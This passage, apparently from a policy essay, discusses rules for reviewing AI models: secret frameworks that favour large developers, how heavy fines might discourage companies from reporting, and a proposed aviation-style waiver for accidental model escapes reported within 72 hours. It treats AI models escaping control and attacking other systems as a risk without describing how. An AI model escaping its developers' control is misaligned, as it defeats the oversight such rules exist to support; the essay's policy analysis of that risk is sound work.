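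Detailed rules can also favour the companies that help write them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large developers had read a White House framework for reviewing models, but the public had not, and the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Publishing the rules would fix part of this. Secret test questions are easier to defend than secret rules, because a company needs to know the requirements but not the answers. The technical panel would also need members who gain from strict tests, such as insurers and the operators of systems that an escaped model might attack.

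The hardest drawback to avoid is making companies less candid. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach itself, and California later sued the company. The state may well have been right to sue, but other companies' lawyers will have noticed what happened. If a rule carries heavy fines, engineers might stop writing down their doubts, and managers might choose not to look for escapes they would have to report.

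Aviation offers a partial answer. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. The redrafted rule could likewise waive the fine for an accidental escape that a company reports within 72 hours and keep the full fine for one it hides. The order to stop using the model would apply in both cases, because it is meant to prevent another escape.
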